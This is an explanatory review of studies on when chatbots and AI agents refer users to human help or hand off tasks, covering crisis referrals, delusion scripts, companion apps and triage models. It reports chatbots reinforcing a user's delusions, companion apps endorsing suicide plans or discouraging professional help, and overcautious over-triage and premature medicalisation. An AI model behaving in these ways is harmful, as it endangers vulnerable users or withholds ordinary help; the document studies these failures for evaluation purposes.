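Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same script can lead to a referral at turn 4 in one run and turn 9 in the next. Suppose a chatbot has a 20 per cent chance of referring the user at each turn, starting with the turn when a referral is due. Its average delay would be four turns, but two runs would differ by at least three turns 57 per cent of the time. A tester who ran two identical chatbots once each would often conclude that one refers users sooner than the other.

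These tests can produce tens of thousands of replies, so testers usually have a language model label which ones contain a referral. Clinicians should label a sample of the replies to check this judge. High agreement on single replies is not enough, because the test measures when the first referral occurs. If the judge wrongly finds a referral in 2 per cent of replies, it will find at least one in 33 per cent of 20-turn conversations that contain none, which makes the chatbot seem to refer users sooner than it does. Clinicians should therefore also mark the turn of the first referral in some whole conversations, so that the tester can compare their answers with the judge's.

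### An early test on ChatGPT-3.5

*Safety of Large Language Models in Addressing Depression* (Heston, 2023) tested 25 counselling chatbots from the public website FlowGPT, all built on ChatGPT-3.5. In a four-message script, the user is depressed, then very depressed, then feels that nobody cares, and finally mentions a stockpile of pills. A nine-message script follows the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and ends with thoughts of death or self-harm.

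Heston recorded when each chatbot first recommended a human counsellor (the first referral) and when it stopped conversing and only insisted on human help (the shutdown).

| Script | First referral, mean message (median) | Shutdown, mean message (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Four messages | 1.96 (1) | 3.72 (4) |
| Nine messages | 3.92 (2) | 8.32 (9) |

Three chatbots recommended a human in their greeting, which counted as message 0. One never recommended a human in either script, and the paper does not explain how it coded that chatbot. For the nine-message script, the coding can be worked out from the published statistics. With three chatbots at 0, only one set of scores from 0 to 9 fits the mean, standard deviation, median and mode: nine chatbots at message 1, four at message 2 and nine at message 9. The chatbot that never recommended a human must therefore have been scored 9, the same as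 one that did so only at the last message, although its time is censored because the script ended before it made a recommendation.

In the same scores, 16 of the 25 chatbots made their first referral by message 2, and the other nine made it at the last message or never. The average is misleading because no chatbot made its first referral between messages 3 and 8, although Heston concludes that the first referral came around the middle of the script.

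Heston also converts message numbers into PHQ-9 scores, which run from 0 to 27. The user has every symptom nearly every day, which is worth three points per symptom, so the conversion multiplies the message number by three. The paper gives the shutdown point as 25 in one place and 27 in another because it uses the mean in one (8.32 × 3) and the median in the other (9 × 3). The first eight messages cover symptoms such as poor sleep and appetite, and the user mentions self-harm only in the ninth, so a chatbot that shut down at message 9 did so as soon as self-harm came up. The scores make the shutdowns sound much later, because both 25 and 27 indicate severe depression.

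When the user ignored the shutdown and went back to the start of the script, 22 of the 25 chatbots resumed the conversation. Only two had given a suicide hotline number when they shut down. ChatGPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but testers should still check whether a chatbot sticks to its referral when the user keeps talking.

### Emergencies described in one message

Newer chatbots recognise most emergencies when the user describes them completely. For *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues wrote 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. Each chatbot received a case as one message, typically about 560 words long, with every fact needed to rate the case's urgency.

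The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5 per cent, each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of an immediate one. Over-triage made up 763 of the 786 errors. The chatbots correctly rated only 19.6 per cent of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. Some of these errors are matters of opinion, because two clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63 per cent of the time on average.

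A test that puts everything in one message cannot measure timing. The chatbot has no reason to wait, cannot ask a question and never sees the user get worse. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test any of this. Many chatbots refer users too late when the danger emerges slowly, though these results might lead a developer to expect referrals that come too early in a real conversation.

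### After the user refuses

The conversations in the study by Nepal and colleagues also open with the user explicitly disclosing a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act, so a referral is due at turn 1. The chatbot's first reply contained a referral in 2,542 of the 2,550 conversations (99.7 per cent), and nearly all of these referrals named a specific service. The timing of the first referral after an explicit disclosure therefore no longer distinguishes general-purpose chatbots, and the 17 in this study would nearly tie on that measure.

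The user then declines up to ten times, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. After that, the user changes the subject by sending ten lines about medieval history.

Average persistence, or the number of refusals a chatbot sustained, ran from 0.01 to 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots gave up after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Five of them illustrate how differently they behaved:

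| Chatbot | Conversations still containing a referral after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

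DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 are among the five least persistent chatbots. But Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply to a refusal and usually raised outside help again after the subject changed, while DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never did the latter. A persistence score alone would not show this difference.

The scripted user also stops refusing referrals after the first reply that lacks one. A chatbot that omits the referral for one turn to ask about safety, but would have repeated it later, gets the same score as one that has dropped it for good. A better timing test would keep the user on the subject for several more turns and measure how long the referral takes to return.

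Nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Repeating a crisis line's number ten times may achieve little if the chatbot never finds out why the user won't call. Chatbots urged outside help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping the user from getting it in only 2.0 per cent of them. Giving up is also a problem, because the less persistent chatbots more often presented themselves as the user's source of support. Nepal and colleagues relate this to *The slow drift of support* (2026), which found that language models take on more professional roles over long conversations about mental health.

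The chatbots persisted only slightly more when the danger was greater, through an average of 4.27 refusals from users who intended to act and 3.01 from those with a passive wish to be dead. Severity made more difference after the change of subject, when the chatbots made a new referral in 68.4 per cent of conversations with users who intended to act and 40.0 per cent of conversations with users who had a passive wish.

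In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer chatbot persisted less than the older one. The only large falls, of about half, were in OpenAI's two pairs, so the results don't clearly show an industry-wide trend. The two Claude pairs were already close to zero. Gemini Flash fell only from 9.94 to 9.33, and some of that drop came from blank replies, which counted as containing no referral. Without those conversations, it fell from 10.00 to 9.75. The results are still a good reason to retest each new version, because a developer that checked only the first reply would have missed the change in OpenAI's models.

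In the study, one language model judged during each conversation whether a reply contained a referral, and a second coded the replies afterwards. They agreed on 98.6 per cent of all replies, but the second model found a referral in 11.4 per cent of the replies that ended a run of refusals. Errors are concentrated in these replies because a run ends early whenever the first model misses a referral. Adding one refusal to each affected conversation had little effect on the results, changing no chatbot's average by more than 0.21. The check against human judgement was more limited, since one member of the research team coded 100 replies.

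Other benchmarks, including VERA-MH and K-Bench, also score multi-turn conversations. Nepal and colleagues know of no earlier test of what happens when a user refuses a referral.

### Thirty days of growing delusions

When a user reveals a problem gradually, chatbots differ even in when they first recognise it. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month. The user begins by mentioning stress at work and asking about online tracking. By day 10 he asks whether someone is targeting people like him. On day 18 he suggests that other people's disbelief proves the manipulation is working, and on day 21 he starts to wonder whether the AI is special. By day 30 he is convinced that the AI is his ally.

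Four psychology students rated every reply on a scale from 1 (takes the user's claims at face value) to 4 (consistently treats them as signs of a mental health problem). Clinical framing first appears at a rating of 3. The researchers also recorded when a model first advised the user to use the chatbot less or stop using it, which they call disengagement.

| Model | First clinical framing (day) | Stable clinical framing (day) | First advice to disengage (day) | Days with that advice |
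|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 21 | never | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 24 | never | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | 22 | 21 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 22 | 27 | 22 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 25 | 28 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | 27 | 25 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 26 | never | never | 0 |
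| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | never | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | never | never | never | 0 |

Sterna and colleagues describe four harmful patterns:

- **Premature medicalisation and disengagement.** Claude Haiku 4.5 treated an ambiguous worry as a clinical problem on day 3 and told the user to step away before helping him test his beliefs.
- **Recognition without safeguarding.** The two GPT-5.1 models came to see the problem but kept offering themselves as helpers.
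- **Delayed and unstable recognition.** Six models changed course only after day 20, and most of them wavered.
- **Co-construction of the delusion.** Four models went along with the user's beliefs throughout.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit none of these patterns, which suggests that the researchers considered their timing about right. But the study never defines when disengagement was due, so "premature" and "delayed" are overall impressions. The script's notes place the first signs of delusional thinking on day 5 and the first explicit belief that he is a target on day 10. If disengagement was due on day 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the advice two days early and the other two gave it two days late. If it was due on day 10, all three were early. Clinicians could settle this by labelling the script, which has only 30 messages.

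The study also shows why a first referral can be a poor measure. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 3 each recommended professional help on day 3 and never again. They would score the same on time to first referral as Claude Haiku 4.5, which recognised the problem fastest, even though DeepSeek-V3 accepted the user's claims for the whole month.

All six models in the delayed group changed course between days 21 and 26. On day 21, the user first asks whether the AI is special, so a question about the models themselves may have prompted the change more than the accumulated evidence did. A version of the script with that question on day 10 would help tell these explanations apart.

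The students agreed poorly at first on when a model had advised disengagement, mostly because the definition was vague. Some counted any advice to see a professional, while others looked for advice to leave the chatbot. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.17, and one student flagged 38 per cent of the replies while another flagged 6 per cent. The researchers then defined the two kinds of advice as separate levels, and one person recoded the flagged replies. When a second person checked 43 of them, the two agreed on 95.3 per cent for advice to disengage (kappa 0.90) and 83.7 per cent for any advice to see a professional (kappa 0.68).

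The study's largest limitation is that it ran only one conversation per model. It can show that models differ widely, but a second run might move any model's first clinical framing by several days. Raters' estimates of when a model reached each milestone typically spanned three days, as large as the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ranking of those two therefore deserves little weight, but the gap between day 6 and never is much harder to attribute to chance. The dates are also a problem, because the paper places all testing in November and December 2025, while Nepal and colleagues list Gemini 3.1 Pro as available only from February 2026.

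Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro never framed the conversation as clinical in this test. In the single-message test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, all three, like every other chatbot tested, tended to rate cases as too urgent. The pace of disclosure probably explains only part of the difference. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked the chatbots to judge urgency, whereas the user in this test asks about technology and never about his own health.

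### Companion apps and adaptive users

In MIRROR-Eval, Liao and colleagues held 960 conversations, half with users who had only suicidal thoughts and half with users who had an explicit plan. They tested four general chatbots and two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI, using three characters on Character.AI. Their judge counted harmful behaviours, such as discouraging professional help or endorsing a plan.

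| Platform | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours | Average harmful behaviours, thoughts only | Average harmful behaviours, explicit plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 12 | 18 |
| Character.AI, "Bully" | 86.7% | 15 | 20 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 11 | 21 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 9 | 15 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 | 4 |
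| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 2 | 2 |

The companion apps and Grok did more harm when the user had a plan, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 did less. Liao and colleagues caution that the judge may simply react more strongly to explicit content, or that the simulated users may behave differently once they have a plan.

Companion apps are also the main exception to the finding that chatbots refer users promptly after an explicit disclosure. When the user had a suicide plan, companion apps gave a crisis referral at some point in only 17.9 per cent of conversations, compared with 96.7 per cent for general chatbots. When the user had only suicidal thoughts, the figures were 5.4 and 82.9 per cent. Nepal and colleagues found a rate of 99.7 per cent, but some of the difference is due to their broader definition of a referral, which included advice to talk to a friend. They also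 tested models directly, without the characters and instructions that a companion app adds. First-referral time is therefore still worth measuring in companion apps.

Recognising a crisis did not prevent harm. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85.0 per cent of its conversations, a higher share than any companion app, but its rate of harmful conversations was similar to theirs.

The paper reports no results by turn, although the judge labelled every turn. The published excerpts give only a rough idea of the timing. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 asked a teenage girl about self-harm in their first reply. In one Character.AI conversation, a man disclosed his preparations at turn 8, but a content filter didn't interrupt until turn 18. The conversation resumed at turn 19, and the man never received a crisis referral. Once clinicians had checked the judge's labels, a researcher could plot how many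 users had not yet received a referral at each turn after the disclosure.

### Users who never need a referral

Every simulated user in the studies by Heston, Nepal, Sterna and Liao and their colleagues ends up needing help, so scoring chatbots by their time to first referral in these studies would not penalise one that refers everyone at turn 1. Weilnhammer and colleagues included routine cases, and the chatbots over-triaged 53.8 per cent of them. Unneeded referrals may be just as common in longer conversations.

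A tester can write scripts in pairs that open with the same messages, such as the first four days of the delusion script. In one version the user goes on to believe that he is a target, while in the other he changes his privacy settings, sleeps better and returns to work. The two versions are identical through message 4, so the chatbot's referral rate up to that point should be the same in both. From message 5 on, the tester can compare how quickly the chatbot refers the user who is getting worse with how often it refers the one who is recovering.

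## Measuring whether agents and triage models wait for the right amount of evidence

Paired scripts can show that a chatbot referred a user who was recovering, or waited too long to refer one who was getting worse, but not how much evidence it should have waited for. To judge that, an evaluator needs a rule for weighing another turn of evidence against the drawbacks of waiting for it, and a record of what the system would have decided at every earlier turn.

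### The rule for a single decision

The simplest rule does not account for time. Under this rule, the system hands off when the chance of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of a human review. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the system hands off when its chance of being right is below 75 per cent.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the thresholds that eight language models followed in practice by having them predict recorded outcomes, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases of that kind, and the researchers worked out the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, this threshold was above 100 per cent, so the fitted line implies that they would escalate most cases even if their predictions were certain to be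 right.

These prompts did not mention costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. GPT-5-mini's threshold of 53 per cent would be right if an error cost about twice as much as a review, and GPT-5-nano's of 91 per cent if an error cost about 11 times as much. A company that replaces one model with another risks changing this trade-off without knowing it.

A model's confidence can also differ from its accuracy. The researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. Average confidence ranged from 76 to 97 per cent across the models, while average accuracy was between 75 and 80 per cent. GPT-5-mini's average confidence of 80 per cent was close to its accuracy of 78 per cent because its errors on different tasks cancelled out. Its confidence was up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high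 on toxic comments.

Telling the models how much worse an error was than an escalation helped most when they could also reason at length. With an error four times as bad, Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice 62.0 per cent of the time at first, 63.9 per cent when the prompt stated this and 78.8 per cent when it could also think before answering. GPT-5-mini rose from 64.7 to 87.1 per cent with both changes. After training on worked calculations of which choice was better, Qwen3.5-9B was almost always right, even on a type of decision left out of its training. A model can therefore learn the arithmetic, but the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure, and without it the trained model was right about 84 per cent of the time. In a conversation nobody supplies this figure, and its true value changes with every message.

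### When another turn pays for itself

Optimal stopping is the mathematics of deciding when to stop gathering evidence and act. At each turn, the system compares the loss from its best decision now with the expected loss from waiting one more turn and deciding then.

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a human review, 4 to an error and 0.1 to each extra turn. The system is 70 per cent sure that it can handle a case alone. Handing off has a loss of 1, and acting alone has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the rule for a single decision favours a handoff.

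The system could also ask one more question. Suppose the answer points to the right decision 80 per cent of the time. In 100 such cases, the system can handle 70 alone, and 56 of those users give a reassuring answer. In the 30 cases it would get wrong, 6 users also give a reassuring answer. The system acts alone in these 62 cases and hands off the other 38. The 6 errors add 24 units of loss and the handoffs add 38, for a total of 62 units, or 0.62 per case. The extra turn raises this to 0.72, so waiting still leads to less loss than handing off at once.

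The next table repeats the calculation for two cases in which waiting does not pay.

| Case | Chance of handling it alone | Cost of a turn | Hand off now | Act alone now | Ask once more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | **0.72** |
| Urgent | 70% | 0.5 | **1.00** | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Doubtful | 30% | 0.1 | **1.00** | 2.80 | 1.10 |

In the urgent case, the answer is just as informative, but waiting for it does too much harm. In the doubtful case, even a reassuring answer would raise the system's chance only to 63 per cent, still below 75. The system would hand off regardless of the answer, so asking the question can't improve the decision.

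With several turns left, the calculation starts at the last turn and works backwards. No questions remain at the last turn, so the system hands off below 75 per cent and acts alone above it. One turn earlier, with a penalty of 0.1 per turn, it should hand off below 50 per cent, ask between 50 and 88 per cent, and act alone above that. The calculation for the turn before uses these results as the loss from waiting. In the routine case, a second question would save 0.05 units after a reassuring answer and nothing after a worrying one. Both are less than the penalty for a turn, so the system should ask exactly one question.

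A system that hands off when it is 60 per cent sure is therefore right to do so at the last turn but wrong one turn earlier. An evaluator who compares the system's threshold with 75 per cent at every turn would miss that error.

### Thresholds that change over time

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies optimal stopping to a small language model that can pass a task to a stronger model partway through writing an answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), the small model estimates its chance of success and either continues or escalates. The decision has the same structure as a handoff to a human, although no human takes part.

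The paper proves that the best policy sets a cut-off at each step and escalates if the estimated chance of success is at or below it. The proof assumes that the signals at different steps are independent, given whether the answer will be right. Real text breaks this assumption because a confusing passage usually produces several uncertain tokens in a row.

The cut-off can rise or fall from step to step, because the work still to be done favours escalating early while the prospect of better evidence favours waiting. Shaikh retracts an earlier draft's claim that the cut-off could only rise, and gives a counterexample.

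In a 40-step simulation, the penalty is 1 unit for an error, 0.15 for an escalation and 0.002 for each step, and the stronger model succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The cut-off starts at about 2 per cent, rises slowly to 8 per cent and jumps to 75 per cent at the last step. If the penalty for each step is ten times as large, the cut-off stays close to 100 per cent for the first 20 steps, falls to about 20 per cent near step 37 and then rises again.

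In the simulation, a rule that ignored future evidence and compared only escalating now with finishing alone escalated 68 per cent of tasks, mostly at the first step, and got 93.4 per cent of final answers right. The optimal policy escalated 40 per cent and got 96.0 per cent right, with less computing. However, a constant cut-off tuned to use the same amount of computing got 95.8 per cent right. Developers who can tune a cut-off on realistic cases may gain little from one that changes over time.

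Bad estimates of the chance of success can do more damage. For the choice between escalating now and finishing alone, with the cut-off set where the two have equal losses, Shaikh proves that bad estimates add at most the loss from an error times the average gap between the estimated and true chances. If an error loses 4 units and the average gap is 5 percentage points, the added loss is at most 0.2 units per case. The worst cases are those in which the model is wrong but looks confident. When 30 per cent of failing tasks in the simulation showed the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent. Escalations also fell, from 47 to 37 per cent of tasks, even though the small model needed more help.

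A test on 257 programming tasks used two real models and a constant threshold, so its results don't cover thresholds that change. Escalating partway through an answer reached about 75 per cent accuracy with 30 per cent fewer tokens than escalating after the answer was complete. The token count weights both models' tokens equally, so it leaves out the larger model's higher price per token.

The model would need two changes to fit handoffs to humans. It applies a fixed penalty for each step, but the harm from delay can grow faster over time or level off. It also assumes that the stronger model is equally likely to succeed whenever it takes over. That is doubtful for long tasks, because an agent that has misunderstood its goal keeps building on the mistake.

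### Moving the moment of help

An evaluator can measure how fast help loses its value by controlling when it arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures this for clarification, in which a human supplies missing information and the agent keeps the task.

The researchers gave agents 84 tasks with incomplete instructions. The missing information was the goal (what to deliver), an input (such as which data to use), a constraint (such as a limit or rule) or background context. The agents could not ask questions, and the researchers inserted the missing information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the number of actions that the model typically needed with full instructions. For comparison, they also ran each task with full instructions from the start and with no clarification.

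The table gives the average percentage chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair.

| Benchmark and missing information | No help | Help at 10% of the task | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
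| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that supplying a missing goal helps only within about the first 10 per cent of the task, while supplying a missing input helps until about halfway. They found no common window for constraints. On MCP-Atlas, agents did no better with the constraint than without it, so timing could not matter. On SWE-Bench Pro, the benefit shrank slowly as the constraint came later but never vanished. They recommend stating constraints before the work begins.

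The windows for goals and inputs come mainly from MCP-Atlas. On SWE-Bench Pro, telling the agent the goal 90 per cent of the way through still raised the success rate from 46 to 71 per cent. Some of those tasks needed only one action, so all five moments fell at the same point, which flattens the curve. Even on MCP-Atlas, supplying an input at the halfway point raised success by only three percentage points.

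The results don't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. In all three SWE-Bench Pro rows, late help beat no help at every point. The only sizeable drop in the table is for inputs supplied at 90 per cent on MCP-Atlas, where the success rate was 25 per cent, compared with 33 per cent without help, and that row is based on 28 combinations of task and model.

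The researchers also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each on a third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three. The averages leave out sessions in which the model never asked, just as a median handoff delay leaves out C5.

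These questions came far too late to supply a missing goal, judging by the MCP-Atlas window. But on TheAgentCompany, the timing of goal information made no clear difference. Success stayed between 8 and 12 per cent no matter when the information arrived, and was 12 per cent without it. The tasks were so hard that agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions. The study therefore shows that the models asked late, but not that asking late reduced their success on these tasks.

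Late help can waste work even when it doesn't change the outcome. On TheAgentCompany, the share of actions before help that a fully instructed agent would not have taken rose from zero when help came at 10 per cent to 21.7 per cent when it came at 90 per cent. Some of those actions may have been useful exploration, so these shares are upper limits on the waste.

The same design could be used for handoffs. An evaluator could stop an agent at set points, give its unfinished work to a person, and record the result and how long the person took to repair the work. For tasks with a checkable outcome, this would directly measure how much harm delay causes, so the evaluator would not have to choose a harm curve. It would not show whether the agent could recognise by itself when to hand off.

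### Letting a triage model decide when it has heard enough

An evaluator can test that ability by revealing a conversation piece by piece and letting the system choose at each point whether to commit or wait. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with emergency triage in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*. Six models read conversations between a nurse and a patient and assigned the patient one of the five Emergency Severity Index levels.

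The first checkpoint came after four utterances, which cover the patient's main complaint. The other four came after 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the remaining conversation. A model that was still waiting at the end had to choose a level. Three clinicians did the same task on 50 of the 425 simulated conversations and were told to commit as soon as they would in practice.

The researchers scored agreement with the recorded level using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises an error more the more levels it spans. The clinicians tended to commit late and scored between 0.887 and 0.943. The models usually committed at the second or third checkpoint, and the best scored 0.295.

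The researchers also made every model choose a level at every checkpoint, and the results suggest that the models did badly for some reason other than their failure to wait. The last column of the table covers the 50 conversations that the clinicians also judged, and the other columns cover all 425 cases.

| Model | Forced choice after four utterances | Forced choice at the end | Full written record | Committed by the second checkpoint | Agreement at its own commitment |
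|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.629 | 53% | 0.295 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.592 | 55% | 0.280 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.701 | 36% | 0.215 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.638 | 43% | 0.195 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.604 | 51% | 0.016 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.612 | 74% | 0.009 |

Waiting longer would not have helped the models much, since five of the six agreed less with the recorded level after the whole conversation than after the first four utterances, and the sixth barely improved. Commitment times also poorly explain the differences between models. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.5-9B committed about equally early, but one had the best agreement and the other was close to chance.

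Further tests showed that the models relied mainly on the opening complaint. Deleting it changed their scores, while deleting later passages made almost no difference. When the researchers moved the complaint to the end, the final score recovered, so its content mattered more than its position. The models could list warning signs from the later turns when asked, but they did not use this evidence well. In the four models where it could be measured, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on. Letting the models reason at length mostly did not help.

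The right waiting time therefore depends on the decision-maker. Gemma-4-31B committed too early by the clinicians' standard, but it probably waited longer than was useful for it, because it put off most of its decisions beyond the first checkpoint and later evidence hardly improved its forced choices. Training it only to wait longer would add delay without making it much more accurate.

The size of the gap between models and clinicians is uncertain. The three clinicians were co-authors of the paper and had between three months and two years of emergency experience. Agreement as high as 0.943 is surprising, because recorded triage levels are unreliable. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which 32.2 per cent met the definition of a wrong level. The simulated conversations may have made the recorded level easier for a person to infer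 than in a real department. The models' forced choices scored much higher, between 0.41 and 0.69, on 50 conversations that clinicians wrote, but no clinicians took the test on that set.

### A model trained to wait or commit

A later study, *DoC* (Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh, 2026), had a more encouraging result. It trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow conversations between ambulance crews and patients, without taking part, and suggest a diagnosis. After every two utterances, the model either waits or names one of 35 conditions, and it can revise its diagnosis later.

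The training data gave the final diagnosis for each conversation but not when someone could first have known it. The researchers estimated that moment with a helper model, which guessed the diagnosis eight times at each point in the conversation. They took the earliest point, after the opening exchanges, from which at least six of the eight guesses stayed correct until the end. They then retrained the helper on the conversations from that point on and repeated the process as long as the estimate moved earlier without reducing accuracy.

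The main model first learned to wait until the estimated moment and then give the diagnosis. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for committing on time, getting the first diagnosis right and staying correct afterwards. The reward for the first diagnosis was +1 if correct, −4.5 if wrong and −1.5 if the model never committed. Under this reward alone, committing scores better on average than never committing once the chance of being right passes 55 per cent, which is another form of the one-shot rule.

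Ge and colleagues report several measures for 60 test conversations. Accuracy at commitment counts a model as wrong if it never commits. Earliness is the share of the conversation remaining when the model first gives the correct diagnosis. The error rate after commitment is the share of decisions, from the first commitment onward, that are wrong or go back to waiting.

| Model | Accuracy at commitment | Accuracy at the end | Earliness | Error rate after commitment |
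|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoC | 76.7% | 80.0% | 66.1 | 16.4% |
| The same base model, trained only on complete conversations | 51.1% | 75.0% | 70.0 | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 82.8% | 80.0% | 71.5 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol, prompted | 75.0% | 81.1% | 75.5 | 18.1% |

The second row shows why final accuracy is not enough. The model trained on complete conversations was nearly as accurate as DoC when given the whole conversation, but its first diagnosis was wrong about half the time. It still scored higher than DoC on earliness, because that measure doesn't count wrong diagnoses made before the first correct one, so a model can score well by guessing often.

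The researchers also measured how often each model waited when its diagnosis would have been wrong and committed when it would have been right. They made the model name a diagnosis at every point, even when it chose to wait. DoC chose correctly between waiting and committing 79.3 per cent of the time. When it waited, its forced diagnosis was usually wrong, but it waited in only about a third of the cases where it would have been wrong.

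One clinician with emergency medical training judged the same 60 conversations point by point. In the run used for this comparison, DoC's first diagnosis was correct in 75.0 per cent of conversations and the clinician's in 68.3 per cent. This is a difference of four conversations, which does not show that DoC is better. On average, DoC gave its first diagnosis 22.0 per cent of the way through a conversation, and the clinician 19.2 per cent. By the end, the clinician was correct in 90.0 per cent of conversations and DoC in 80.0 per cent.

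The clinician then reviewed DoC's decisions alongside the correct answers and rated 35 helpful, 5 neutral and 20 harmful. In one harmful case, the patient felt feverish and was shivering, and a crew member remarked on sunburn and asked how long the patient had been outside. DoC suggested heat stroke before the reply. The diagnosis was correct, but the clinician judged it too early because an infection could cause the same symptoms. The case still scores as a success on both accuracy at commitment and earliness. In another case, DoC never committed, although the crew measured a blood sugar of 52 and gave the patient glucose.

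### Why the two studies disagree

The triage models committed earlier than the clinicians and did far worse, while DoC committed slightly later than a clinician and did about as well. Training explains only part of this difference, because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol beat the clinician early in the conversation without special training for the ambulance task. They are newer than the models in the triage study, which may have helped.

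A bigger difference is that a commitment ended the case in the triage study, so a clinician who was unsure had good reason to wait. In the ambulance study, both the clinician and the models could revise a diagnosis two utterances later. An early guess does less harm when it can be corrected, and the clinician who started at 68.3 per cent corrected many early guesses. The triage design is closer to a handoff, because a handoff usually ends the AI system's part of the conversation.

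The percentages also don't show how much dialogue each system had processed. Ambulance conversations average 117 utterances, so 22 per cent of one is about 26 utterances. That is more than a whole simulated triage conversation, which averages about 20.

The tasks differ too. Many conditions become recognisable as the crew describes symptoms and starts treatment, and only nine of the 35 appeared in the test. A triage level also depends on a forecast of how many hospital resources the patient will need. When Ge and colleagues applied their method to interviews in which doctors take a patient's history, with 33 possible diagnoses and only 162 conversations for training, accuracy at commitment was 51.2 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached only 53.6 per cent. These results make it risky to generalise that AI systems commit too early or that training fixes the problem.

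### A replay test for handoffs

The two designs can be combined into a test that separates poor use of evidence from poor timing:

1. Collect complete conversations that continue past the point where a handoff was due, and include some that never need one.
2. Replay each conversation from the start, adding one turn at a time. At every turn, let the system hand off or continue, and record its choice. The first handoff is the one that counts for delay.
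3. At every turn, also make a separate copy of the system answer whether the case needs a human. The answer must not enter the main run, where it could influence the next choice.
4. Work out the best achievable time for each conversation.
5. Report the accuracy of the system's decisions beside the delay, and count a needed handoff that never came as an error.

The fourth step is the hardest. One standard is the turn when the conversation first contains enough evidence. Zhu and colleagues' generator helps because it creates triage conversations from hospital records and logs the first turn at which each fact appears. It also hides the recorded triage level from the models that write the dialogue. Experts could mark which facts determine the triage level, and the best achievable time would be the turn when the last of those facts appears.

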